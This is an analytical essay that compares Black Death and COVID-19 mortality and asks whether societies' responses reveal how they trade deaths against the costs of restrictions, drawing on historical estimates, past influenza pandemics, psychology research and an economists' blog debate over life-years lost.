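# Whether the Black Death comparison shows how societies weigh catastrophic risk against the costs of prevention

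## The Black Death, COVID-19 and what people infer from comparing them

The Black Death was a plague pandemic that swept Europe, the Middle East and North Africa in the mid-fourteenth century. In proportion to population, it was the deadliest epidemic in history. COVID-19, caused by a new coronavirus that began spreading around the world in early 2020, killed a far smaller share of people. It also led most governments to impose restrictive measures, meaning rules that limit movement, trade or contact to slow a disease, from quarantine to stay-at-home orders. People have since compared the two to argue about how much death a society will tolerate before it accepts the burdens of prevention. Some conclude that people would rather put up with mass death than live under restrictions, while others conclude that modern societies give up too much to avoid far fewer deaths. Historians object that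 the comparison does not show any preference.

### When the plague came and how many it killed

Plague is a disease of rodents that people catch mainly from the bites of fleas carrying the bacterium *Yersinia pestis*. *The Economic Impact of the Black Death* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2020) puts the death rate among medieval people who fell ill with the bubonic form at 70 to 80 per cent, generally within ten days of the first symptoms. The earliest trace of the pandemic may be near Lake Issyk-Kul in Kyrgyzstan, where gravestones record a burst of deaths in 1338 and 1339. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* cites ancient DNA that ties those deaths to the Black Death. According to *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean*, plague spread from the Black Sea to Byzantine lands in August and September 1347, to Sicily in October,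 and to Egypt and southern France in November. It reached England in June 1348. The first wave was over by the early 1350s, but plague kept returning for centuries.

The death toll is less certain. Nineteenth-century historians, working from chronicles, estimated that the plague killed a quarter or more of Europe's people. Recent estimates are higher. DeWitte (2014), in *Mortality Risk and Survival in the Aftermath of the Medieval Black Death*, gives 30 to 50 per cent. Jedwab and colleagues report a range of 40 to 60 per cent, and their population-weighted average across 274 localities matches the lower figure. Benedictow (2021), in *How Many People Died in the Black Death?*, concludes from about 300 local studies that 60 per cent is a cautious estimate, and he dismisses the older fractions as guesses without evidence.

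The disagreement comes largely from how historians estimate deaths where they have no records. The good local records come from parts of England, France, Italy and the Netherlands, and scholars have applied the death rates found there to places with no direct evidence, such as Bohemia and Finland. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022), in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity*, tested this extrapolation with pollen. Medieval farming needed many workers, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less grain, and forest should have spread over the abandoned land. They compared pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands for the centuries before and after the Black Death. Cereal pollen fell sharply in parts of Scandinavia, France, western Germany, Greece and central Italy, but farming continued or even expanded in much of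 central and eastern Europe, Ireland and Iberia.

The pollen data are strong evidence against a uniform death rate of 50 or 60 per cent, but nobody can yet convert pollen into population figures, and central and northern England and the Low Countries had too few sites to include. Researchers also disagree about towns. Izdebski and colleagues suspect that urban records push the estimates up, since at least three quarters of the people in every region lived in the country. Jedwab and colleagues call it a misconception that the Black Death hit towns harder, because black rats were abundant in both town and country. The only approximate national rate that Benedictow considers sound is for rural England. Most current estimates fall between 30 and 60 per cent of Europe's population, and 40 per cent seems a fair middle figure for rough arithmetic.

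### COVID-19 on the same scale

Governments reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023. This is certainly an undercount, because many countries tested little or record causes of death poorly. Excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, are the better measure. The latest estimate from the World Health Organization (WHO), in *World health statistics 2026* (2026), is 22.1 million for the same four years. In 2021, the worst year, there were 10.4 million excess deaths, and total deaths worldwide were 17.9 per cent above the expected level. The estimate includes people who died of the virus without a diagnosis and people who died because the pandemic disrupted their medical care. Anyone who blames restrictive measures for part of that disruption will not want to attribute the resulting deaths to the disease, but the total does not separate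 them.

Reported COVID-19 deaths amount to 0.09 per cent of a world population of 7.8 billion, and excess deaths to 0.28 per cent, or about one person in 350. The Black Death killed perhaps two Europeans in five, which would be a share about 140 times as large as the excess deaths. The range of 30 to 60 per cent for the Black Death puts the multiple between about 100 and about 200.

This compares one continent with the whole world, which exaggerates the contrast. Jedwab and colleagues judge that no one can estimate the death rate for Asia or the Middle East. But the 25 to 50 million people who died in Europe alone made up 7 to 14 per cent of the world population, which *Societal Impacts of Pandemics* (Patterson, McIntyre and colleagues, 2021) puts at 365 million. That is still 25 to 50 times COVID-19's share.

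Comparing death tolls also doesn't show how dangerous each disease was, because COVID-19's toll came with restrictions and, later, vaccines, while people had very little to stop the plague. Patterson and colleagues put COVID-19 deaths per case at 0.25 to 3 per cent and thought the lower end more likely. The infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, should be lower still, since many infections are never counted as cases. Overwhelmed hospitals would have raised that rate, but even if COVID-19 had infected everyone, it would very probably have killed a much smaller share of people than the Black Death did.

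The victims also differed in age. *A critical review of anthropological studies on skeletons from European plague pits* (Bramanti, Zedda and colleagues, 2018) includes 600 skeletons from East Smithfield, a London burial ground of 1348–49. About 30 per cent belonged to people under 20, and the most common age group was 5 to 15. In the first COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, about 80 per cent of deaths were among people aged 60 or over, and later studies confirmed this pattern, according to *COVID-19 Mortality and Progress Toward Vaccinating Older Adults*, a report on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website.

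DeWitte's work on the East Smithfield skeletons complicates this a little, because it suggests that older adults, and people of any age who were already in poor health, were more likely to die than others. The two findings are compatible, because many of the dead can be young even when risk rises with age, if the population itself is young. But the evidence is shaky. Godde, DeWitte and colleagues (2025) note in *Selective mortality during famine and plague events in medieval London* that studies of age and plague mortality contradict one another, possibly because researchers estimate age from bones in different ways.

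Years of life lost combine the number of deaths with how long each victim would otherwise have lived, which can only be estimated roughly for the Black Death. If the average plague victim lost 20 years and the average COVID-19 victim 10, then averaged over everyone alive at the time, the plague took about eight years per European and COVID-19 about ten days per person. The assumed figures are debatable, but no plausible change to them closes the gap, which is wider in years than in deaths. PAHO's *COVID-19 eliminated a decade of progress in global level of life expectancy* (2024) reported that global life expectancy fell by 1.8 years between 2019 and 2021. The average person lost far less than that, because life expectancy describes how long a newborn would live if one year's death rates lasted for a lifetime, and the pandemic's death rates did not last.

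### The inference in its two forms

Nobody in particular owns the argument from these figures. It is a recurring one, and it helps to write out the steps. The version on which societies tolerate mass death goes like this:

1. The Black Death killed a third to a half of Europe's people, or more, within a few years.
2. The people who lived through it went on trading, travelling and gathering, and did not accept lasting restrictions to stop it.
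3. What a society does in the face of a danger shows how it weighs that danger against the cost of avoiding it.
4. Therefore societies will tolerate mass death rather than live under restrictive measures.

The version on which societies now overpay starts from the other end:

1. COVID-19 killed a far smaller share of people than the Black Death did.
2. Modern societies nevertheless shut down much of their economic and social life to contain it, which earlier societies did not do against much worse diseases.
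3. What a society does in the face of a danger shows how it weighs that danger against the cost of avoiding it, so modern societies must put a much higher price on each death avoided.
4. That price is too high, and the older weighing was nearer the mark.
5. Therefore modern societies overpay to prevent deaths.

Both versions depend on the third premise, that people's conduct in 1348 was a guide to what they valued. If that is false, the first version fails and the second loses its benchmark. The second also needs its fourth premise, a value judgement that the history of plague can't establish. The fourteenth century is an odd source for that judgement, given that Europe's population did not recover until the middle of the sixteenth. A defender can drop the medieval benchmark and argue directly that the harms of the measures outweighed their benefits, which may be a good argument but doesn't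 rely on the Black Death.

In practice people mix the two. The historian Niall Ferguson, in a talk that Mind Matters reported in *Critical Lessons From the COVID Crisis* (2021), took the highest estimate of COVID-19's toll then available, 0.26 per cent of the world's population, and called it trivial beside the Black Death. That figure is close to WHO's current estimate. He thought the pandemic was remarkable instead for its economic, social and political fallout. Patterson and colleagues also concluded that the main danger came from disproportionate reactions to the virus, but they were writing in December 2020, when 1.7 million deaths had been recorded. WHO's later estimate is 13 times as large. Neither Ferguson nor Patterson and colleagues objected to prevention as such. Ferguson contrasted America's failure with the testing, tracing and quarantine of Taiwan and South Korea, and Patterson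 and colleagues thought that Taiwan's swift, fairly short measures had left it among the places with the least damage.

### When conduct reveals a preference

Economists call the idea in the third premise revealed preference, which means inferring what people value from what they chose among the options they had. A shopper who buys tea when she could have bought coffee for a price she could afford presumably preferred tea, but we can't infer that if the shop had no coffee. Economists use the same reasoning to estimate the value of a statistical life from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. This value is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. Stated preference is what people tell a pollster or a survey experimenter they would choose. No such surveys exist from the fourteenth century, so the medieval half of the comparison has to rest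 on revealed preference alone.

Moving from a shopper to a society makes the inference harder. Four conditions have to hold:

- There was an option to do otherwise.
- People knew about it.
- They could afford it.
- Those who decided spoke for those who bore the result.

Comparing how societies responded to epidemics can mislead if they did not have the same options, as Ferguson's own talk shows. He pointed out that governments in 1918 and 1957 could not have confined people to their homes, since in 1957 hardly anyone could work or study there. If that is right, their milder response to influenza is no evidence that they valued lives less. But it is only partly right for 1918, when closures of schools and public places were common. The response that year can therefore reveal something about how people weighed those closures, but not how they would have weighed measures they lacked.

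In 1348 one obstacle to prevention was a lack of knowledge. Physicians had no theory of germs, and Jedwab and colleagues date the first use of the term quarantine to 1377. Food shortages were a separate obstacle. Martin Bauch and Ulf Büntgen, whose research the University of Cambridge described in *Volcanic eruptions set off a chain of events* (2025), argue that volcanic eruptions around 1345 cooled the climate and ruined harvests around the Mediterranean. Venice, Genoa and Pisa bought grain from the Black Sea to prevent famine, and the ships most likely carried infected fleas. Turning those ships away would have kept out the plague, at least for a time, but people would have gone hungry, so letting them dock doesn't show that a city chose plague over mere inconvenience.

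Differences in death rates between medieval cities do not show how much each city cared about preventing deaths either. Bauch and Büntgen think that Milan and Rome probably escaped the plague because they did not need to import grain. Jedwab and colleagues put the death rate at 80 per cent in Trento and 45 per cent in nearby Verona, and they attribute much of this local variation to chance.

For COVID-19 the first two conditions clearly hold, and the third holds much better in rich countries than in poor ones. Representation holds least well. Most of those who died were old, while Patterson and colleagues observe that the disease posed little physical risk to most of the labour force and the measures against it posed a large economic one. Even an elected government that ordered a lockdown (a general order to stay at home or close most workplaces, schools and shops) was trading one group's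 risk against another group's losses, so its decision need not match how any single person would have weighed the two.

### Where the three views part

The tolerance view, the overpayment view and the historians' no-choice view differ first on whether medieval people had a real alternative in 1348. The tolerance view depends on their having had one, while the no-choice view holds that they did not. The overpayment view could still be right in either case, provided it is argued from modern costs and benefits and no longer uses the Black Death as a benchmark.

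They also interpret the change between 1348 and 2020 differently. People may now value each life more, or they may simply have more means to protect it. A society with more money, better science and jobs that people can do from home will take more precautions even if its values have not changed. People who hold the overpayment view tend to assume that values changed, but the size of the two death tolls does not show which explanation is right.

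Judging whether prevention was worthwhile requires comparing its cost with the deaths it averted, which nobody observes directly, rather than with the 22 million that happened anyway. The cost is also hard to measure, because some of the economic damage came from voluntary distancing, which is people reducing their contacts for fear of infection, without being ordered to. That damage would have occurred under any policy. The larger its share of the total, the less the restrictions themselves cost, and the harder it is to maintain that people would rather have carried on as normal.

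## The view that societies accept mass death more readily than lasting restrictions

People who hold the tolerance view accept that an epidemic frightens people into staying at home, but they think the fear wears off. In their view, people will make real sacrifices for some weeks or months, and will then accept a higher risk of dying rather than continue to put up with the inconvenience of staying safe. Their main example is COVID-19, because people lost patience with restrictions while the virus was still killing thousands a day. They see the Black Death as an extreme case of the same behavior.

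Stated this way, the view does not depend on the Black Death. Its supporters can cite societies that understood infection and had governments able to close schools, which avoids many of the problems with medieval evidence.

### Two influenza pandemics without lockdowns

A new influenza virus emerged in China in early 1957 and had reached more than 20 countries by June. *Global Mortality Impact of the 1957-1959 Influenza Pandemic* estimates that it caused 1.1 million excess deaths worldwide, with a range of 0.7 to 1.5 million. That was about 0.04 per cent of the world's population, or one seventh of the share killed by COVID-19. Another new strain appeared in Hong Kong in July 1968. *Revisiting the 1957 and 1968 influenza pandemics* (Honigsbaum, 2020) cites an estimate of 1 to 4 million deaths from this strain, including about 100,000 in the United States and more than 30,000 in Britain. People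 under 65 accounted for half of the deaths from pneumonia and influenza, according to *Fifty Years of Influenza A(H3N2) Following the Pandemic of 1968* (Jester, Uyeki and Jernigan, 2020).

Neither the 1957 nor the 1968 influenza pandemic led to a lockdown in Britain or the United States. *Public Health and Medical Responses to the 1957-58 Influenza Pandemic* (Henderson, Courtney and colleagues, 2009) is the fullest account of the American response in 1957, when Henderson helped to run federal influenza surveillance. State health officers met in Washington in late August, before the main wave, and decided to rely on a vaccine and on nursing most patients at home. They deliberately chose not to cancel conferences, church gatherings or sporting events. Schools closed only where too many pupils or teachers were ill. President Eisenhower asked Congress for only $2.5 million in case of an epidemic,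 according to *America Is on the Road to Relapse, Not Recovery*, a Financial Advisor column that contrasts 1957 with the response to COVID-19. In 1968 schools or colleges closed in 23 states, but *The 1968 Influenza Pandemic and COVID-19 Outcomes* (Taylor, Boulos and Memoli, 2022) found no broad distancing or containment measures, and much of the country carried on as usual.

Some commentators thought this reflected badly on the governments of 2020. spiked's *The last pandemic couldn't even stop Woodstock* (2020) attributed the absence of border checks and strict isolation to "a different attitude towards health threats". If that is right, the tolerance view has evidence it lacked for the fourteenth century, because rich, literate societies could have imposed closures but chose to accept the deaths.

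The health officers saw "no practical advantage" in closing schools or curtailing gatherings because they did not think either would slow the spread. They thought quarantine was useless because so many people travelled and so many infections were too mild to notice. These were judgements about what works, so they are little evidence of how many deaths the officers would have accepted to keep schools open if closing them had seemed effective.

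Restrictions were an option in the 1957 influenza pandemic, but most of those in charge did not believe they would work. They may have been wrong. The reopening of schools that September seems to have set off many of the local epidemics, and in 1959 a World Health Organization consultation concluded that avoiding crowds could lower an epidemic's peak, as *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* recounts. In June 1957, a Dr Kitching had already written to the *British Medical Journal* that swift government action might save hundreds of thousands of lives. Singapore advised the public to avoid crowded places and closed its schools for almost two weeks, though it closed them because of illness and absenteeism, according to *Influenza Pandemics in Singapore, a Tropical, Globally Connected City*.

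Americans did put effort into vaccination, the one form of prevention they trusted. Six manufacturers released about 30 million doses between August and October. Air & Space Magazine's *How the U.S. Fought the 1957 Flu Pandemic* reports an estimate that a million more Americans would have died without the vaccine. That estimate is hard to believe, because the vaccine was at best 60 per cent effective and most of it arrived as the epidemic was peaking. Even if all 30 million people vaccinated would otherwise have caught the virus, the magazine's own figures of 20 million infections and 116,000 deaths imply that the vaccine directly prevented about 100,000 deaths at most. Henderson and colleagues conclude that it had no appreciable effect on the course of the pandemic. But the effort counts against the idea that people were indifferent.

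It is also doubtful how much of the toll the public could see, and people can't be said to have tolerated deaths they didn't know about. Henderson and colleagues report 62,000 excess deaths in the United States over six months, of which only 19,000 were recorded as pneumonia or influenza. The rest appeared only in the figures for all causes. The second wave of deaths, early in 1958, came without any reported community-wide epidemics, and the government's chief epidemiologist could only guess that many small outbreaks had caused it. In Britain, the health ministry worried that a prominent warning would provoke newspaper coverage, and a publisher held back a book on influenza for fear of frightening readers.

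To people at the time, the 1957 pandemic looked much like a bad winter. The 62,000 deaths were about 7 per cent more than the 830,000 expected, whereas COVID-19 raised deaths worldwide by 17.9 per cent over the whole of 2021. Ordinary influenza had caused 53,000 excess deaths in the United States in the winter of 1943–44 and would cause 57,000 in 1963. In England and Wales, and in Canada, the excess death rate in the now forgotten epidemic of 1951 was nearly 50 per cent higher than in the 1957 pandemic, according to *1951 Influenza Epidemic, England and Wales, Canada, and the United States*. Hospitals in both countries coped, and in 1957 there were hardly any intensive care units for a lockdown to protect. spiked concedes the point about hospitals and adds that neither influenza pandemic had an equivalent of Bergamo, the Italian city that COVID-19 overwhelmed in March 2020.

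Comparisons of death tolls can also mislead. By Taylor and colleagues' own figures, which stop in January 2021, COVID-19 had already killed more than twice the share of Americans that the 1968 pandemic did, although they call the two tolls comparable after adjusting for population. At about the same stage, the columnist Justin Fox calculated that COVID-19 had been at least four times deadlier in the United States than the 1957–58 pandemic. In Britain, despite a lockdown, COVID-19 caused 55,000 excess deaths between March and early May 2020, compared with about 20,000 in the entire 1957–58 pandemic.

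Above all, neither pandemic lasted long enough to make people choose between lasting restrictions and lasting danger. The 1957 virus swept the United States in about three months, and an outbreak that investigators followed closely in one Louisiana parish was over in four weeks. For evidence of how people make that choice, supporters of the tolerance view have to look to the later stages of COVID-19.

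### How the COVID-19 restrictions ended

England dropped most of its legal COVID-19 restrictions on 19 July 2021. Between then and the end of the year, about 20,000 people in the United Kingdom died within 28 days of a positive test, roughly as many as the 1957 pandemic had killed there, and no new lockdown followed. In February 2022, COVID-19 was killing around 2,000 Americans a day while state after state dropped mask rules. Officials who wanted people to feel that the pandemic was over urged them to live with COVID-19 as they did with influenza. *Does medical humanities matter?* traces this comparison through the changing public argument. Some American states went further and cut health officials' powers to impose such rules again.

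The lifting of Covid restrictions is much better evidence for this view than the response to the 1957 flu pandemic. Governments knew that the restrictions had some effect, and newspapers printed the deaths every day. Supporters of the view argue that the restrictions would have stayed if people had weighed those deaths as they did in the spring of 2020.

But a confirmed case had become much less likely to end in death. In early January 2021, as England entered its third lockdown, the United Kingdom was confirming nearly 60,000 cases a day, and deaths rose to about 1,200 a day later that month. In July, cases again passed 45,000 a day, but deaths stayed at around 100 a day over the following weeks. Some of the difference arose because the people infected in the summer were younger and testing caught more mild cases, but most of it was probably due to immunity, since more than two thirds of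 adults had by then received two doses of vaccine and many others had been infected. The decision to let people meet when perhaps one confirmed case in 500 ended in death is not evidence that the country would have accepted the same at one in 50.

Restrictions also saved fewer lives after vaccination. In 2020 a person who avoided infection for nine months might then be vaccinated, so delay saved lives. Once everyone at high risk had been offered a vaccine, and it was clear that the virus would not disappear, further restrictions mostly postponed infections. Someone who valued a life the same throughout would have supported strict rules in 2020 but opposed them after that point.

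China is a harder case for the critics. Its government kept some of the world's strictest measures for almost three years, then abandoned them in December 2022, shortly after street protests. Few Chinese people had been infected before then, and many of the oldest had not had a booster. Later estimates of excess deaths over roughly the next two months range from about one million to nearly two million. This comes closer than anything in Britain or America to a society dropping restrictions and accepting the deaths. But the Omicron variant was already spreading despite the controls, so keeping them might not have kept the virus out, and the public had no vote on either policy. China's long period of restrictions also fits badly with the claim that people will tolerate them for months at most. Australia and New Zealand kept their borders largely shut for about two years with considerable public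 support, although a closed border was easier to bear where life inside it was fairly normal.

### Why people might put up with mass death

Supporters of this view can also cite several psychological reasons why a large death toll might move people less than it should. The best known is that people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, which the psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), Slovic asks why people who will go to great lengths to rescue one victim become indifferent when that victim is one of many.

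In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) looked for the number of victims at which indifference begins. They showed 208 Swedish students a photograph and short description of a starving girl, a starving boy, or both together, and asked how much they would give, up to 70 kronor. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. When another 168 students gave away money they had just earned, the averages were closer, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor, and the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test. In a third experiment, the researchers recorded activity in the muscles used in smiling while students looked at one, two or eight children. Both donations and muscle activity fell as the number of children grew.

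The finding is not secure. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) compared charitable appeals about one victim with appeals about many and found no difference in their effect. In a 1997 experiment described by the Australian Psychological Society, people were more willing to send aid that would save 1,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than aid that would save the same number in a camp of 250,000. A plague like the Black Death kills a large share of the population, so this result suggests that people would, if anything, be more concerned about it.

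In *Public risk perception and emotion on Twitter during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dyer and Kolic (2020) looked for numbing outside the laboratory. They counted words associated with emotion, death and analysis in about 20 million English and Spanish posts from 12 countries, written between March and June 2020. As daily deaths rose, people wrote more about death but used fewer words of anger and anxiety. Attention to the death rate followed a curve like the one for how people perceive brightness or weight, in which each further increase has to be larger to be noticed. Dyer and Kolic read this as numbing. It could equally be the shock wearing off, because the emotional language peaked in March, when the pandemic was new, and then declined as time passed as well as when deaths rose.

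Even if numbing is real, it explains only part of how people respond to an epidemic. People give money to a distant child out of compassion, but they stay away from crowded rooms largely out of fear for themselves and their families. A person can be numb to a national death count and still be very frightened of catching the disease.

People who hold this view mean something closer to fatigue. *Lockdown Fatigue* (Goldstein, Levy Yeyati and Sartorio, 2021) compared restrictions, movement and deaths in 152 countries up to the end of 2020. Lockdowns reduced deaths at first, but after about four months of strict rules the effect was much weaker, partly because people had begun to move around more. Petherick and colleagues (2021) found a more selective kind of fatigue in surveys from 14 countries over much of 2020. As the months passed, people kept their distance less but wore masks more. I think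 they were saving effort by relaxing the harder precaution and keeping the easier one, which suggests that tolerance of restrictions depends on what they demand as well as on how long they last.

A third mechanism is blame. People tend to judge harm caused by action more severely than equal or greater harm allowed by inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron tested it in 1990 by asking people to imagine an influenza that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent it but would itself kill some children. Vaccination would make a child safer if it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, yet many participants would accept only a much lower risk. A government that thinks about blame in the same way will hesitate to close businesses, because the owners will know who ruined them and the people saved will never know that the closure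 saved them.

Chappell (2021), in *Pandemic Ethics and Status Quo Risk*, finds the same omission bias in the COVID-19 pandemic. American regulators paused a vaccine after about one recipient in a million developed dangerous blood clots, and several European countries suspended another while they were short of doses. Officials described the pauses as caution, but Chappell argues that they probably raised the total risk. These examples are persuasive evidence of bias in vaccine policy, but they fit the tolerance view poorly, because many of the same governments were imposing severe restrictions at the time. Omission bias should make restrictions both slow to start and slow to end, because once a lockdown is in force, lifting it becomes the act that attracts blame.

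None of these mechanisms would show that people prefer the deaths. If someone sees the numbers side by side and agrees that the vaccine was the safer choice, then the earlier refusal was a mistake.

### From a familiar toll to a plague

Seasonal influenza causes 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths a year worldwide, according to an estimate quoted in *Changes in influenza-associated excess mortality in China between 2012–2019 and 2020–2021*, and road crashes kill about 1.2 million people. Societies don't close schools every winter or ban cars to prevent these deaths. Holders of the view can fairly say that societies accept well over a million preventable deaths a year because preventing them would be inconvenient.

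Societies do a great deal to reduce these dangers, through vaccines, speed limits and seat belts. They refuse drastic action, which makes sense at this level of risk. Influenza and traffic together kill about one person in 5,000 each year. If the Black Death killed two in five Europeans over about five years, it killed about one in 12 each year, a rate some 400 times as high. Someone who would not give up driving to avoid the smaller risk might give up nearly everything to avoid the larger one, without any change in values. People's tolerance of deaths from influenza and traffic therefore doesn't show whether they would tolerate deaths on the scale of the Black Death.

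A holder of the view might explain the gap by numbing, in which people react less to each additional death as the toll rises. Dyer and Kolic cite an earlier study in which people's sensitivity to war deaths grew roughly as the number of deaths to the power of 0.32. On that curve, the Black Death would feel only five times as bad as COVID-19, though its toll was about 140 times as large. But the curve describes reactions to statistics about other people, and actual restrictions have not followed it. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* gives excess deaths per 100,000 people per year as 598 for the pandemic of 1918, 41 for 1957 and 17 for 1968, but warns that the methods differed. The figure for COVID-19 in 2021 was about 130. Closures were common in 1918, rare in 1957 and 1968, and almost universal in 2020. The death rate can't be the whole explanation, because governments in 2020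 had means that their predecessors lacked, but the two pandemics without lockdowns were the mildest of the four.

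## The view that modern societies pay too much to prevent far fewer deaths

The same death tolls can also support the opposite lesson, because COVID-19 was far less deadly than the Black Death, yet governments took far costlier measures against it. Niall Ferguson drew this contrast in a 2021 talk. As Mind Matters reported it, he compared COVID-19's confirmed deaths, 0.066 per cent of the world's population, with a plague that may have killed a third of humanity. He thought the closest match was the "Russian flu" of 1889–90, which hardly anyone remembers, and he noted that mortality in Britain in 2020 was similar to that of 1951, which is also a forgotten year. By contrast, he said, American federal debt had grown so steeply relative to the economy that someone unaware of recent events would assume a third world war had broken out.

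Debt is a poor measure of what the restrictions cost. The rise in debt Ferguson described began with the 2008 financial crisis, and much of the borrowing in 2020 paid for support to households and firms, which transfers money rather than consuming resources. Britain also had two national lockdowns in 2020, so the similarity between its death toll that year and in 1951 can't show that the country would have been fine without them.

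Critics of the COVID-19 response often conflate three claims: that the measures cost too much, that they worked poorly, and that the public never wanted them. Each needs its own evidence, because a lockdown could save many lives and still cost more than they justified, and a popular measure could achieve nothing. The claims about cost and effectiveness can even conflict. If stay-at-home orders saved few lives because frightened people were already staying at home, the orders can't have done much of the economic damage either.

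### Caplan's calculation

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, tried to put a number on the cost in November 2020. Caplan (2020), in *Life-Years Lost*, counted both the harm of the disease and the harm of the reaction in years of life:

1. A year in the COVID era is worth about 10 months of normal life to the average American, or 5/6 of a normal year. Each month under those conditions therefore loses 1/6 of its value.
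2. Americans had lived that way for eight months, so each had lost 8 × 1/6 = 4/3 of a month.
3. For 330 million people, that comes to 440 million months, or about 37 million years.
4. The *New York Times* had recently reported that the virus had cost 2.5 million years of potential life. Dividing 37 million by 2.5 million gives about 15.

The estimate of 2.5 million years of life lost was probably too high for the deaths it covered, because the underlying study assumed that the victims would otherwise have lived as long as other Americans their age, though many were already ill. *The pandemic how bad is it really* (2021) describes a later estimate by Troy Quast and colleagues of 3.9 million years lost in the whole first year of the pandemic, or 9.2 years per death.

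The 10 months were Caplan's own guess, which he considered conservative, and his Twitter followers agreed with it in a poll. When he asked them about their own lives, they reported a much smaller loss than they had attributed to the average American. Caplan took this as a sign that they did not tend to exaggerate, but it could equally mean that people overestimate how badly others are faring.

Caplan said that the cost of prevention has to be weighed against the harm it prevented, so he did not treat the ratio of 15 as proof that prevention had done more harm than good. He had to guess how many more years of life Americans would have lost if they had carried on as normal. He could believe that the loss would have been double or, with effort, triple. He gave "a tiny chance" to 5 times and ruled out 15. He concluded that prevention as a whole, including voluntary precautions, had very likely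 cost more than it was worth, though some of it was worthwhile. In December 2021 he repeated the figure of 15 on Econlib, an economics blog, without this qualification, and called the response arguably the greatest overreaction in American history.

### How many deaths the precautions averted

Scott Sumner, another economist who wrote for Econlib, replied the next day. He asked readers to imagine that a billion-dollar travel ban had kept the virus out of the United States entirely. The ban would look like an infinite overreaction if its cost were compared with the harm endured, which would be zero, but most Americans would gladly have paid for it. Sumner thought that about two million Americans would have died if nobody had taken precautions, given an infection fatality rate of about 0.6 per cent. He therefore reduced Caplan's ratio from fifteen to one to two to one, or perhaps five to one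 if the count extended to 21 months.

Sumner's ratio of two to one is about right. Goldstein and Lee (2020), in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, estimated 11.7 years of life lost per American death. Fewer than 275,000 Americans had died when Caplan first wrote, so a toll of two million implies about 1.7 million averted deaths, or 20 million years of life saved. Quast's estimate of 9.2 years per death gives 16 million. Caplan's figure of 37 million years is about twice either total.

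Caplan's conclusion still holds with Sumner's death toll, but only if a year of COVID life is worth 10 months of normal life. If it is worth 11, the cost halves to 18 million years and roughly equals the benefit. A result that depends on a one-month difference in a Twitter poll deserves little trust. Sumner thought the poll had no value, because people complain too much, forget the benefits, are bad with numbers and lose nothing by answering carelessly. He wrote that he might have said 5/6 himself if asked in a bar, but that most of his own losses were small and he was glad to stop flying to the office.

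The same method leads to the strange result that 48 years of COVID-style restrictions would have been worthwhile to prevent the Black Death, if they could have done so. On the rough figures used earlier, the plague shortened the average European's life by about eight years, and the calculation assumes that restrictions take away a sixth of the value of the time people spend under them. Caplan's method may show that what Americans did in 2020 wasn't worthwhile, but it doesn't support the idea that people in 1348 struck a better balance.

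### Henderson's reply

David Henderson, a third economist on the blog, joined in a few days later. He recalled in Econlib's *Bryan Caplan's Defective Demarcation of Libertarians on Covid* that he had opposed lockdowns in a radio interview on 22 March 2020 and called for an end to them that April. In Econlib's *Response to Scott Sumner on Covid Caution*, he judged Caplan closer to the truth than Sumner, but he made what is probably the most damaging objection to the poll.

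Caplan had asked people to compare life in the COVID era with normal life, but normal life was not an option because the virus was there whatever the government did. Henderson argued that the poll should have measured the burden of regulation by comparing a year of COVID-19 without regulation to a year with some. He admitted that this would be hard to ask, because the answers would mix how people value their lives with their guesses about the risk of dying.

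On most other points Henderson took issue with Sumner:

- **Masks.** Sumner had called them trivial. Henderson replied that this was one man's taste, and that Caplan at least had 476 answers.
- **Who died.** Early Italian data suggested to Henderson that the victims were disproportionately old people with two or more existing illnesses, so Sumner was wrong to play down the difference between them and everyone else.
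- **Nursing homes.** About a third of American deaths by June 2020 had occurred there. Henderson endorsed a reader's view that the restrictions had done nothing for these people, and added that the governors of New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania had made matters worse by requiring homes to take infected patients. A reader who worked in a Pennsylvania hospital answered that homes there could refuse.
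- **The fatality rate.** Henderson remembered 0.25 per cent, less than half of Sumner's figure.
- **The subject of the argument.** He thought Sumner kept shifting between government rules and precautions of every kind, while Caplan had meant both.

He did agree with Sumner that people are wrong to treat a 1 per cent risk of death as small. In 1964, American coal mining, a notoriously dangerous job, killed one miner in 623, or about 0.16 per cent.

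The calculation depends most on the fatality rate, and Henderson's figure of 0.25 per cent was too low. At that rate, the virus would have killed 825,000 Americans if it had infected all of them. About 800,000 had already died, although many people had never caught it and vaccines had protected many others. Sumner made this point in the comments. He also conceded that Henderson was right about the poll, and that a world without any precautions was only a thought experiment, since people were bound to take some. He said the real dispute was over government mandates. Caplan's 37 million years can't settle that dispute, because the figure includes the effects of voluntary precautions.

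Another objection is to the use of years of life as the unit. By that measure, it is wrong to save six 80-year-old men, with about eight years left each, instead of one 20-year-old with 56. *YLL or VSL?* (2020) points out that the value of a statistical life is highest in the middle of life and roughly the same at 20 and at 80, so by that measure saving the six is clearly right. The choice of unit is partly a moral one, but it affects the verdict on COVID-19 more than the verdict on the Black Death, because so many of those who died of COVID-19 were old.

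### Losses that fear would have caused anyway

Patterson and colleagues thought it essential to know how much of the disruption came from the virus and how much from the reaction to it. Caplan's poll can't separate the two. One Econlib reader wrote that the worst part of the pandemic was the fear of losing someone, which would remain, or grow, if everyone relaxed their precautions. Another asked whether Caplan was assuming that a year with the virus and no precautions would have been worth 12 months. In effect he was, and if that year would have been worth less, he can attribute less of the loss to prevention.

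Caplan's colleague Tyler Cowen (2020), in *Bryan Caplan on the cost of Covid*, argued that people cut their movements mainly in response to risk and much less in response to orders. Sweden had calmer official messages, and Brazil had a president who denied the danger, yet both economies suffered. Critics could fairly mock the closing of parks, he wrote, but they could not say how a government could avoid most of the losses when the public was afraid. If the reaction to the virus was so expensive, the sensible response, in his view, was to subsidise vaccines, tests and treatments that would end it sooner.

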